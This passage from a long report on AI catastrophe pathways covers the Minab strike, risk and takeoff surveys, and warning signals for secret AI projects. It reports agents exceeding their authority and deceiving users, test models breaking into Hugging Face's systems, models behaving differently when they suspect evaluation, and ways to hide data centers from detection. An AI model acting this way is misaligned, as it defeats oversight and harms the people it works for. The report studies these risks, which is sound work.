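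The strike stemmed from a years-old mistake in US records, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar account, citing the *Los Angeles Times*.

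People disagree about how much AI contributed to the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In their view, the site was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

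But the officials behind Bloomberg's account also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission described the intelligence differently, finding that US forces had acted on inadequately checked information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

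Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes it as a tool for quickly summarizing documents. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders can't settle these questions.

No published evidence indicates that AI ordered the strike on its own. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in this case.

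The strike is therefore evidence about the risks of acting quickly and relying on AI. Nothing suggests that Maven or Claude was misaligned, meaning that it pursued a goal its makers didn't intend. The military had a false record, and it struck so many targets so quickly that nobody caught the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster.

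The war also partly fits Christiano's worry about measurable goals. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, argued that leaders had confused the number and speed of strikes with progress toward victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the military had hit most of its listed targets, yet the war continued. Armies counted bombs and bodies long before they had AI, but AI makes it much easier to raise those numbers.

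Central Command responded to the Minab strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes could well save lives, but they also make the military more dependent on AI, and the new checks can fail too.

A second incident more closely resembles Critch's story about a false warning. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, CNN reported in September that AI-produced intelligence had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Before anyone discovered the error, the United States moved forces to compel an inspection of the ship. One source said this nearly started a war. If the report is accurate, people's trust in a mistaken AI system was enough to bring two nuclear powers close to fighting.

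### Would slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take a long time to transform society, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and workers, managers and lawmakers have to change how they do things. Factory owners, for example, had to reorganize production to benefit from electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people should have years to notice mistakes and correct them.

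Narayanan also argues that slow adoption can slow invention, because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from practical use, as self-driving cars did over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, he cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it.

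Figures from 2026 still support this account for ordinary workplaces. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. Most American businesses still don't use AI, so the economy is very different from the one in Critch's stories.

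AI adoption varies widely around these averages, however. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, and it already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The US military was using the AI system Maven in war while many offices were still deciding whether to buy a chatbot. A few organizations that adopt AI early can do a lot of damage if they control weapons or build the most capable models.

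Extra time also helps only if people use it. The analyst noticed the change at Minab almost seven years before the missile hit, but the main database was still wrong. People can start correcting an unexpected harm only after someone notices it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) acknowledges that AI companions and some harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. It also notes that some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not appeared.

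Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of human control to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, points out this limit. Their objection is therefore strongest while AI still needs much human help. It is less reassuring to someone who expects AI to do nearly all work better than people, as Kulveit's scenario requires.

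### How an organization's size changes the danger

A large organization can spread a mistake widely. If thousands of businesses and government offices use the same model, they may all have the same fault at the same time. Christiano's chain of failures could begin this way. The businesses and offices may also find it hard to stop using the model once they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. A group of ten people that builds a faulty system has no customers or army relying on it at the start.

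Large companies also have political influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI developers already have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation. A small group would more likely have to hide to avoid regulation.

In other ways, size makes an organization safer, because a large one can employ people whose only job is to find problems. In the US military, lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers normally check targets again in the last day or two before a strike. A small team may have nobody to spare for such work. But a large staff can still miss an obvious mistake when its databases don't share information, as happened in the Minab strike.

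Large organizations also attract attention. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats demanded explanations from the Pentagon. Journalists and UN investigators worked out much of what had happened. If a dozen unknown people caused a similar accident with AI, investigators might not know where to look. But scrutiny doesn't guarantee answers, as the Pentagon's long silence shows.

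Companies with valuable businesses also have something to lose. Albergotti notes that Uber's self-driving program shut down after a single accident, and that a similar incident ended the San Francisco robotaxi service of General Motors' Cruise. A company that fears falling behind may still accept that risk, as the racing model implies, and a government at war doesn't have to worry about losing customers. Fear of loss also restrains companies most when people can see the harm and know who caused it. People can blame one company for a robotaxi crash, but they can't blame any one company when they gradually lose influence to thousands of them.

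## How likely do researchers think each pathway is?

The survey that compares catastrophe scenarios most directly is now more than six years old. In August 2020, three researchers wrote to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 of them replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else:

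- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Several AIs that seek influence fail together, as in Christiano's more violent ending.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI makes a war between people much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't show that respondents agreed the scenarios were about equally likely. Most respondents thought at least one scenario was quite unlikely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for the single hostile AI scenario ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from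 0 to 6.

About 69% of respondents said they already thought a sudden takeover was less likely than when they entered the field. They may have come to think that something else would happen first, so this doesn't show that they had stopped believing in a fast takeoff.

These answers predate ChatGPT, so they record past views. Respondents also didn't specify who would build the AI. The 10% to 12.5% for a single hostile AI is not an estimate for small groups, because a company with a million chips could build that AI as easily as a dozen people could.

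### Newer surveys of catastrophic risk

Later surveys have divided the risks differently. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of them chose the risk of people using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly toward putting less into misaligned AI. This shows which problem they thought was neglected, not necessarily which they thought more likely. One critic complained that the organizers had mostly invited people with similar views and had given them memos promoting work on AI-enabled power seizures.

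Experts outside this circle also worry about powerful organizations. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks separately. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave each of five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Centralized power was one of the five, along with dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

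The most careful recent estimates come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work.

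| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

The panel didn't split the AI risk between small groups and large developers, and its definition leaves out much of what large organizations might do. It doesn't count, for example, a president using AI to seize a country without killing anyone, or people slowly losing their influence over automated institutions while remaining healthy. A separate question partly covers seizures of power. The median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

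The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Almost anyone could launch a cyberattack, but the other two causes involve systems that belong to large organizations.

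### How fast do they expect a takeoff to be?

Surveys provide more evidence about speed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some questions concerned what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

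About 300 respondents judged a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but only a 20% chance to explosive progress within two years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance to AI becoming vastly better than people in that time. For the 30 years after human-level AI, the median estimates were 80% and 60%. The answers had hardly changed since 2016, although AI had changed a great deal.

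In July 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of about 30 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, down from 42 months the previous November (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2021). They gave a 25% chance to a gap of eight months or less, which is roughly what counts as a fast takeoff here. They gave about a 1% chance to a gap of less than a day and 12% to one of more than 50 years.

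Some prominent forecasts of advanced AI have moved much earlier since METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than the world's best human team. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected such systems soonest of them, gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

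In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of having such researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Christiano, long the main defender of gradual progress, now says AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these forecasters belong to a small, close-knit circle, and that even within it most people expect such extreme dangers to be a few years away.

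The forecasting panel was far less alarmed in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert's central estimate for the date was 2050. The panel answered six months before METR's report, so some panelists may have since changed their minds.

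The recent alarm is about a fast takeoff inside a large developer. There is evidence that Anthropic is speeding up with the help of an enormous number of chips, but that gives little reason to expect a dozen people to overtake it.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

People define "fast" very differently. Greenblatt's 3% for a small team covers a rise of less than two weeks, while the AI Impacts questions allow two years or five. A takeoff forecast also means little without an exact definition of its starting point. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. Adding the 30-month takeoff to the first date gives superintelligence in early 2030, before the first general AI. This sum is only illustrative, since medians from different questions don't really add up like this and the forecasts were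 made a year apart.

Greenblatt's estimate also uses a narrower definition of "small" than this report. It would not cover a breakthrough by a start-up such as Recursive, which counts as a small group here but can rent far more than his limit of 32 H100s. A new method could also come from a larger group. Greenblatt thinks that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models were the main route to it. Most of the remaining 35% or so would go to outcomes involving better-funded groups or slower rises.

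Estimates also differ in what they assume. Respondents to the 2020 survey took a catastrophe as given. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributes 12.5% of that risk to a single hostile AI, they put the chance of that kind of catastrophe at 1.25%. The 12.5% is not comparable with Greenblatt's 3%, which is the chance of a breakthrough, whether or not anyone is harmed.

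Scenarios also overlap. The percentages for the 24 risks in the MIT study add up to more than 145%, so they can't be shares of one total. A disaster that involves a dangerous capability, a cyberattack and a government with too much power would count toward all three risks.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The median was 10%, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome and so can't be more likely. The dates were even less consistent. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation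 only by 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its account of an early question about AI progress after a critic showed that it had confused predictions about the panel's opinion with predictions about AI.

The answers also depend on who is asked. People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe usually thought one was fairly likely before they started. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can watch unreleased models improve, but their employers profit from high expectations. Academics said colleagues might think them cranks for taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

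Experts have underestimated AI progress before, which gives some reason to lean toward faster progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the forecasting panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

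Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. These results concern what AI can do, so they don't show who is right about how dangerous it is or about the risk from small groups.

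### Why the likelier path need not carry more of the risk

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, the chance that a small group gets there first would not be its share of the risk. The share also depends on how often disaster would follow. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- A small group builds superintelligence first with a probability of 3%, and disaster follows 80% of the time. This path contributes 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4 percentage points of risk.
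- A large developer is first with a probability of 97%, and disaster follows 10% of the time. This path contributes 0.97 × 0.10 = 9.7 points.

The total risk is 12.1%. The small group accounts for a fifth of that, although the group has only a 3% chance of being first. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption | Risk from a small group | Risk from a large developer | Small group's share |
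|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.4 points | 9.7 points | 20% |
| Disaster always follows a small group's success | 3.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| A small group is first 15% of the time | 12.0 | 8.5 | 59% |
| Disaster follows a large developer's success 2% of the time | 2.4 | 1.9 | 55% |
| Disaster follows a large developer's success 50% of the time | 2.4 | 48.5 | 5% |

In this example, the large developer contributes more risk even if a small group that got there first would be certain to cause disaster, because that certainty adds only 0.6 percentage points of risk. The large developer is about 32 times as likely to be first, so the small group would have to be more than 32 times as dangerous to contribute more risk. With the other numbers unchanged, the small group would contribute more if its chance of being first rose above 11%, or if the large developer's chance of disaster fell below about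 2.5%.

This helps explain why people with similar views about small teams can worry about different things. Someone who trusts large companies to build superintelligence safely should worry mostly about the unlikely case where a small team builds it first. But someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence would put the chance of disaster near 100% whoever builds it first, so each group's share of the risk would nearly match its chance of being first.

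The example leaves out groups that come second. In the starting case, a large developer succeeds without a disaster 87.3% of the time. If a small group later caused a disaster with a copied model in 5% of those cases, that would add about 4.4 percentage points to the risk, more than the small group's sudden breakthrough does. The total for small groups would then be 6.8 points, much closer to the large developer's 9.7 but still below it.

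### What would change their minds?

People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have named some fairly specific results that would change their forecasts. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. Beating people at day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many of the forecasters already expected AI to do that by 2027.

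Field and colleagues also asked researchers what would change their views. Eight mentioned coding ability, and one professor gave the example of 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. Five wanted to see AI do a piece of research by itself, even unreliably, such as finding a new algorithm or training a model. Claude's part in the Riemann proof comes close to this. But 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can come up with research ideas, because a person chose which approaches to pursue.

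METR's report changed Lifland and colleagues' forecast more than any other single piece of evidence. They think the report implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and their own model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. Their forecast should therefore move later if AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than they think, as Tadepalli argues, or if the acceleration fades. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is among the most worried, said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. A skeptic of the intelligence explosion made a similar complaint about METR's report, because Anthropic had removed so much from it.

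The small-team view depends mainly on how capable language models can become. Byrnes would have to reconsider if a language model founded a company and built it into a billion-dollar business without human help. A commenter on his essay suggested that people should become much more confident that AI needs a new method if language models haven't fully automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032, when easily available data and rapid growth in computing power may run out. They would still need separate evidence that a small group could develop that method before a large one.

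Better evidence about speed might not settle how dangerous a takeoff would be. The eight experts in METR's pilot gave a median of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but they still disagreed. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would still prevent the worst outcomes.

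## What warning would each pathway give?

A large developer can't easily hide its preparations for superintelligence, but those of a dozen people with ten chips would be almost invisible. Even with a large developer, the signs that outsiders see best, such as new data centers, show the company's capacity but not how it is using it. The table shows who could see each signal and how early. The third column covers a state or company that conceals a large project. The lead times are rough judgments because nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

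| Signal | Large developer | Hidden large project | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and power use | Anyone with satellite images, months or years ahead | Spy agencies, perhaps during construction | None |
| Chip purchases | Suppliers and analysts, months ahead | Suppliers, if someone checks their records | None, or a small cloud bill |
| Investment and revenue | The public, years ahead | A few officials or executives | None, unless investors fund it |
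| Benchmark trends | Staff first, the public months later | Insiders only | Probably nothing unusual until near the end |
| Share of research done by AI | Staff, perhaps a year ahead; outsiders if the company tells them | Insiders only | Little use, if people make the breakthrough |
| Incidents | Staff, customers or victims, at any time | Victims, who may not know the source | Perhaps none before the final system |
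| Hiring | Rivals and journalists, months ahead | Colleagues, if many specialists disappear | Friends and former employers |
| Silence in publications | Weak, because companies already keep secrets | Stronger, if a whole field goes quiet | Very weak |

### Buildings, chips and money

Epoch AI looks for large AI data centers in the news and in satellite images, then uses permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and computing capacity, according to its *Methodology*. It has counted 96 sites with a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Companies also announce their plans, and satellite images provide an independent check on what they publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

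Analysts know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the data centers it had identified housed only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

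404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the researchers' tracking misses many sites below 100 megawatts and can't always establish who uses a site. Even a well-documented data center could be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of automated AI researchers. Spending has also risen steeply for years, so another steep rise would do little to help predict when a takeoff will begin.

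### What happens inside the company

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model kept inside the company produces none of these signals. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards, and the company may let them change its code or launch training runs. A fast takeoff inside a large developer would depend on models like these, so the public could be using months-old products to judge the danger.

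The most useful figures would be the share of research that AI does and the rate at which unreleased models improve. Outsiders learned something about both at Anthropic, but only because the company gave METR access, and Anthropic then removed much of the best evidence.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require companies to disclose more and explicitly cover internal use. As Kwon and Casper described the laws in January 2026, both require quarterly summaries of that use. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. But regulators get summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check. Both leave important terms undefined, such as what counts as using a model "extensively". Only California's law protects employees who report problems.

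The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company uses only internally, though the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a company released its system.

Quarterly reports would also be slow in a takeoff. If a company's research moved at ten times the normal pace, even a 15-day deadline would allow five months of normal progress before a report was due.

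*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies describe their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. Companies could publish some of this and report the rest privately to regulators, which would reduce the risk of helping competitors. Regular figures on how much research is done by AI would be more useful than a single assessment, because a takeoff would show up as a change in the trend.

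### Incidents as warnings

AI agents that misbehave in small ways may give a more direct warning. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The report was based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used them.

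METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Part of the evidence is a collection of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far:

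- 18 come from METR's own tests of the agents' abilities.
- 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.
- Two come from companies that shared them anonymously.

In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were mostly trying to finish a hard task or to make it look finished.

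These numbers are a poor guide to which company has the most dangerous models. Anthropic accounts for most of the public cases partly because it publishes detailed descriptions of them, and a company that published nothing would appear to have had none. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much worse incidents.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew the source (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026; The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

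A week later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report certain serious events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the requirement would apply only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption is a large gap in an early-warning law, because a dangerous ability may well appear first in a test.

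### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models showed almost no awareness of being tested until recently, but came close to American ones within a few months.

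A misaligned model might behave well during a test and badly afterward. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

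*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, which was the less expected result. The gap was 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5 to 24% of the real ones.

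Models that correctly guessed they were supposed to respect the warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that mistook the warnings for malicious instructions they were supposed to resist. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its results substantially. The test cases were approximately matched to real ones.

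A test can therefore raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. Tests are still useful for comparing models because, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also monitors real work inside the company and has other AI agents search for failures. A regulator who sees only the test scores would miss much of this evidence.

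### How well could someone hide a large project?

A company can hide its work inside a known data center, but a government that also wants to hide the building has a harder job. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The 10-megawatt limit comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

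The cooling for a cluster of 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records don't help much in detecting a cluster of that size either, because millions of businesses use a similar amount.

Ten thousand chips running at 40% of their top speed for three months could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than training GPT-4 took. Small sites are also becoming more of a concern as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could do the work of about 100,000 H100s.

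These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. About a million chips may remain unaccounted for even after a careful search of ownership records, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Power is less of an obstacle to hiding a data center than it seems. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A state could also build underground, where observers might see the excavation without knowing what it was for. Most large sites would still need power lines, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power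 through buried ones.

Secret AI chips are more likely to be hidden underground or in disguised industrial sites than under the sea, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Teague and colleagues think that cooling and power would be manageable underwater but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the work about every three hours, and engineers can't easily replace a cable in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Heat from a working capsule would probably escape notice in deep or rough water, but satellites could spot the construction, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

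Paper records and people may reveal more than satellites. Even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some point. Data centers also need many other specialized parts, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking those suppliers' records and inspecting suspicious sites. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers can help too, at least while the project still employs many people.

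A sudden stop in publishing has revealed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him. A similar stop would be harder to notice in AI because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret. It would be easier to notice if dozens of university researchers in one specialty stopped publishing and changed jobs within the same few months.

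### Why a small group gives so little warning

The group in Byrnes's story would escape nearly all of this. Ten H100s draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes. The group might not even need data-center chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis. The group would have no product before superintelligence, so it would have no customers to complain and no revenue to report. Its test scores would look unimpressive until close to the end.

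Incidents might not give timely warning of a small group's breakthrough either. A large developer's agents do millions of small tasks, and some go wrong while the agents are still weak enough to stop. A small group's system might do very little in the outside world before it could do enormous harm.

Observers could still watch for papers about learning methods, well-known researchers who leave to start something of their own, and surprisingly good results on small hardware. Byrnes expects much of the early work to be public, so the essential idea might be in print years ahead, but it would be hard to recognize. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed little hardware. All were good enough to be used in leading models, yet none set off a takeoff. Treating every important result on small hardware as a warning would therefore have produced only false alarms so far.

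If 2,000 small teams were working on new methods and reviewers wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones each year, they would raise about 400 false alarms over ten years. If one dangerous team appeared in that time and the reviewers had an 80% chance of flagging it, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. If there were only a 3% chance that such a team existed, which is Greenblatt's estimate for his narrow version of the story, the figure would be about one in 17,000. The team and error numbers are invented, but with moderately different ones, nearly all alarms would still be false. Reviewers could telephone 40 teams a year, but no government could justify shutting them all down.

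Well-funded start-ups are much easier to watch because they are few and well known. If one unexpectedly canceled a product, stopped publishing and rented ten times as many chips, its cloud provider would notice the extra chips at once. But the provider wouldn't know whether the company had made a breakthrough or was spending heavily on an idea that would fail.

### Would anyone act on a warning?

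AISI did act on a warning. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around October 1, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reassessing their design. After the July break-in, OpenAI also brought in outside security advisers and arranged an assessment with METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026).

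Both organizations had a definite event to respond to. AISI could also stop its own tests without losing customers or letting a competitor overtake it. A company in the middle of a takeoff would lose much more by pausing, and its evidence would probably be less clear. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on the assumptions, so readers could disagree about whether it shows a reason to stop or ordinary progress.

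A government that found a hidden data center would still have to decide what to do about it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detection but not what response would deter a violation. A government that hadn't chosen a response beforehand could spend much of a short takeoff choosing one.

If people lost influence gradually, they would have plenty of time to notice and plenty of public data, including workers' share of income and the number of companies that use AI. But these figures change slowly and for many reasons, and nobody has agreed on a level at which companies or governments should stop handing work to AI.

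## Which responses work against which pathway?

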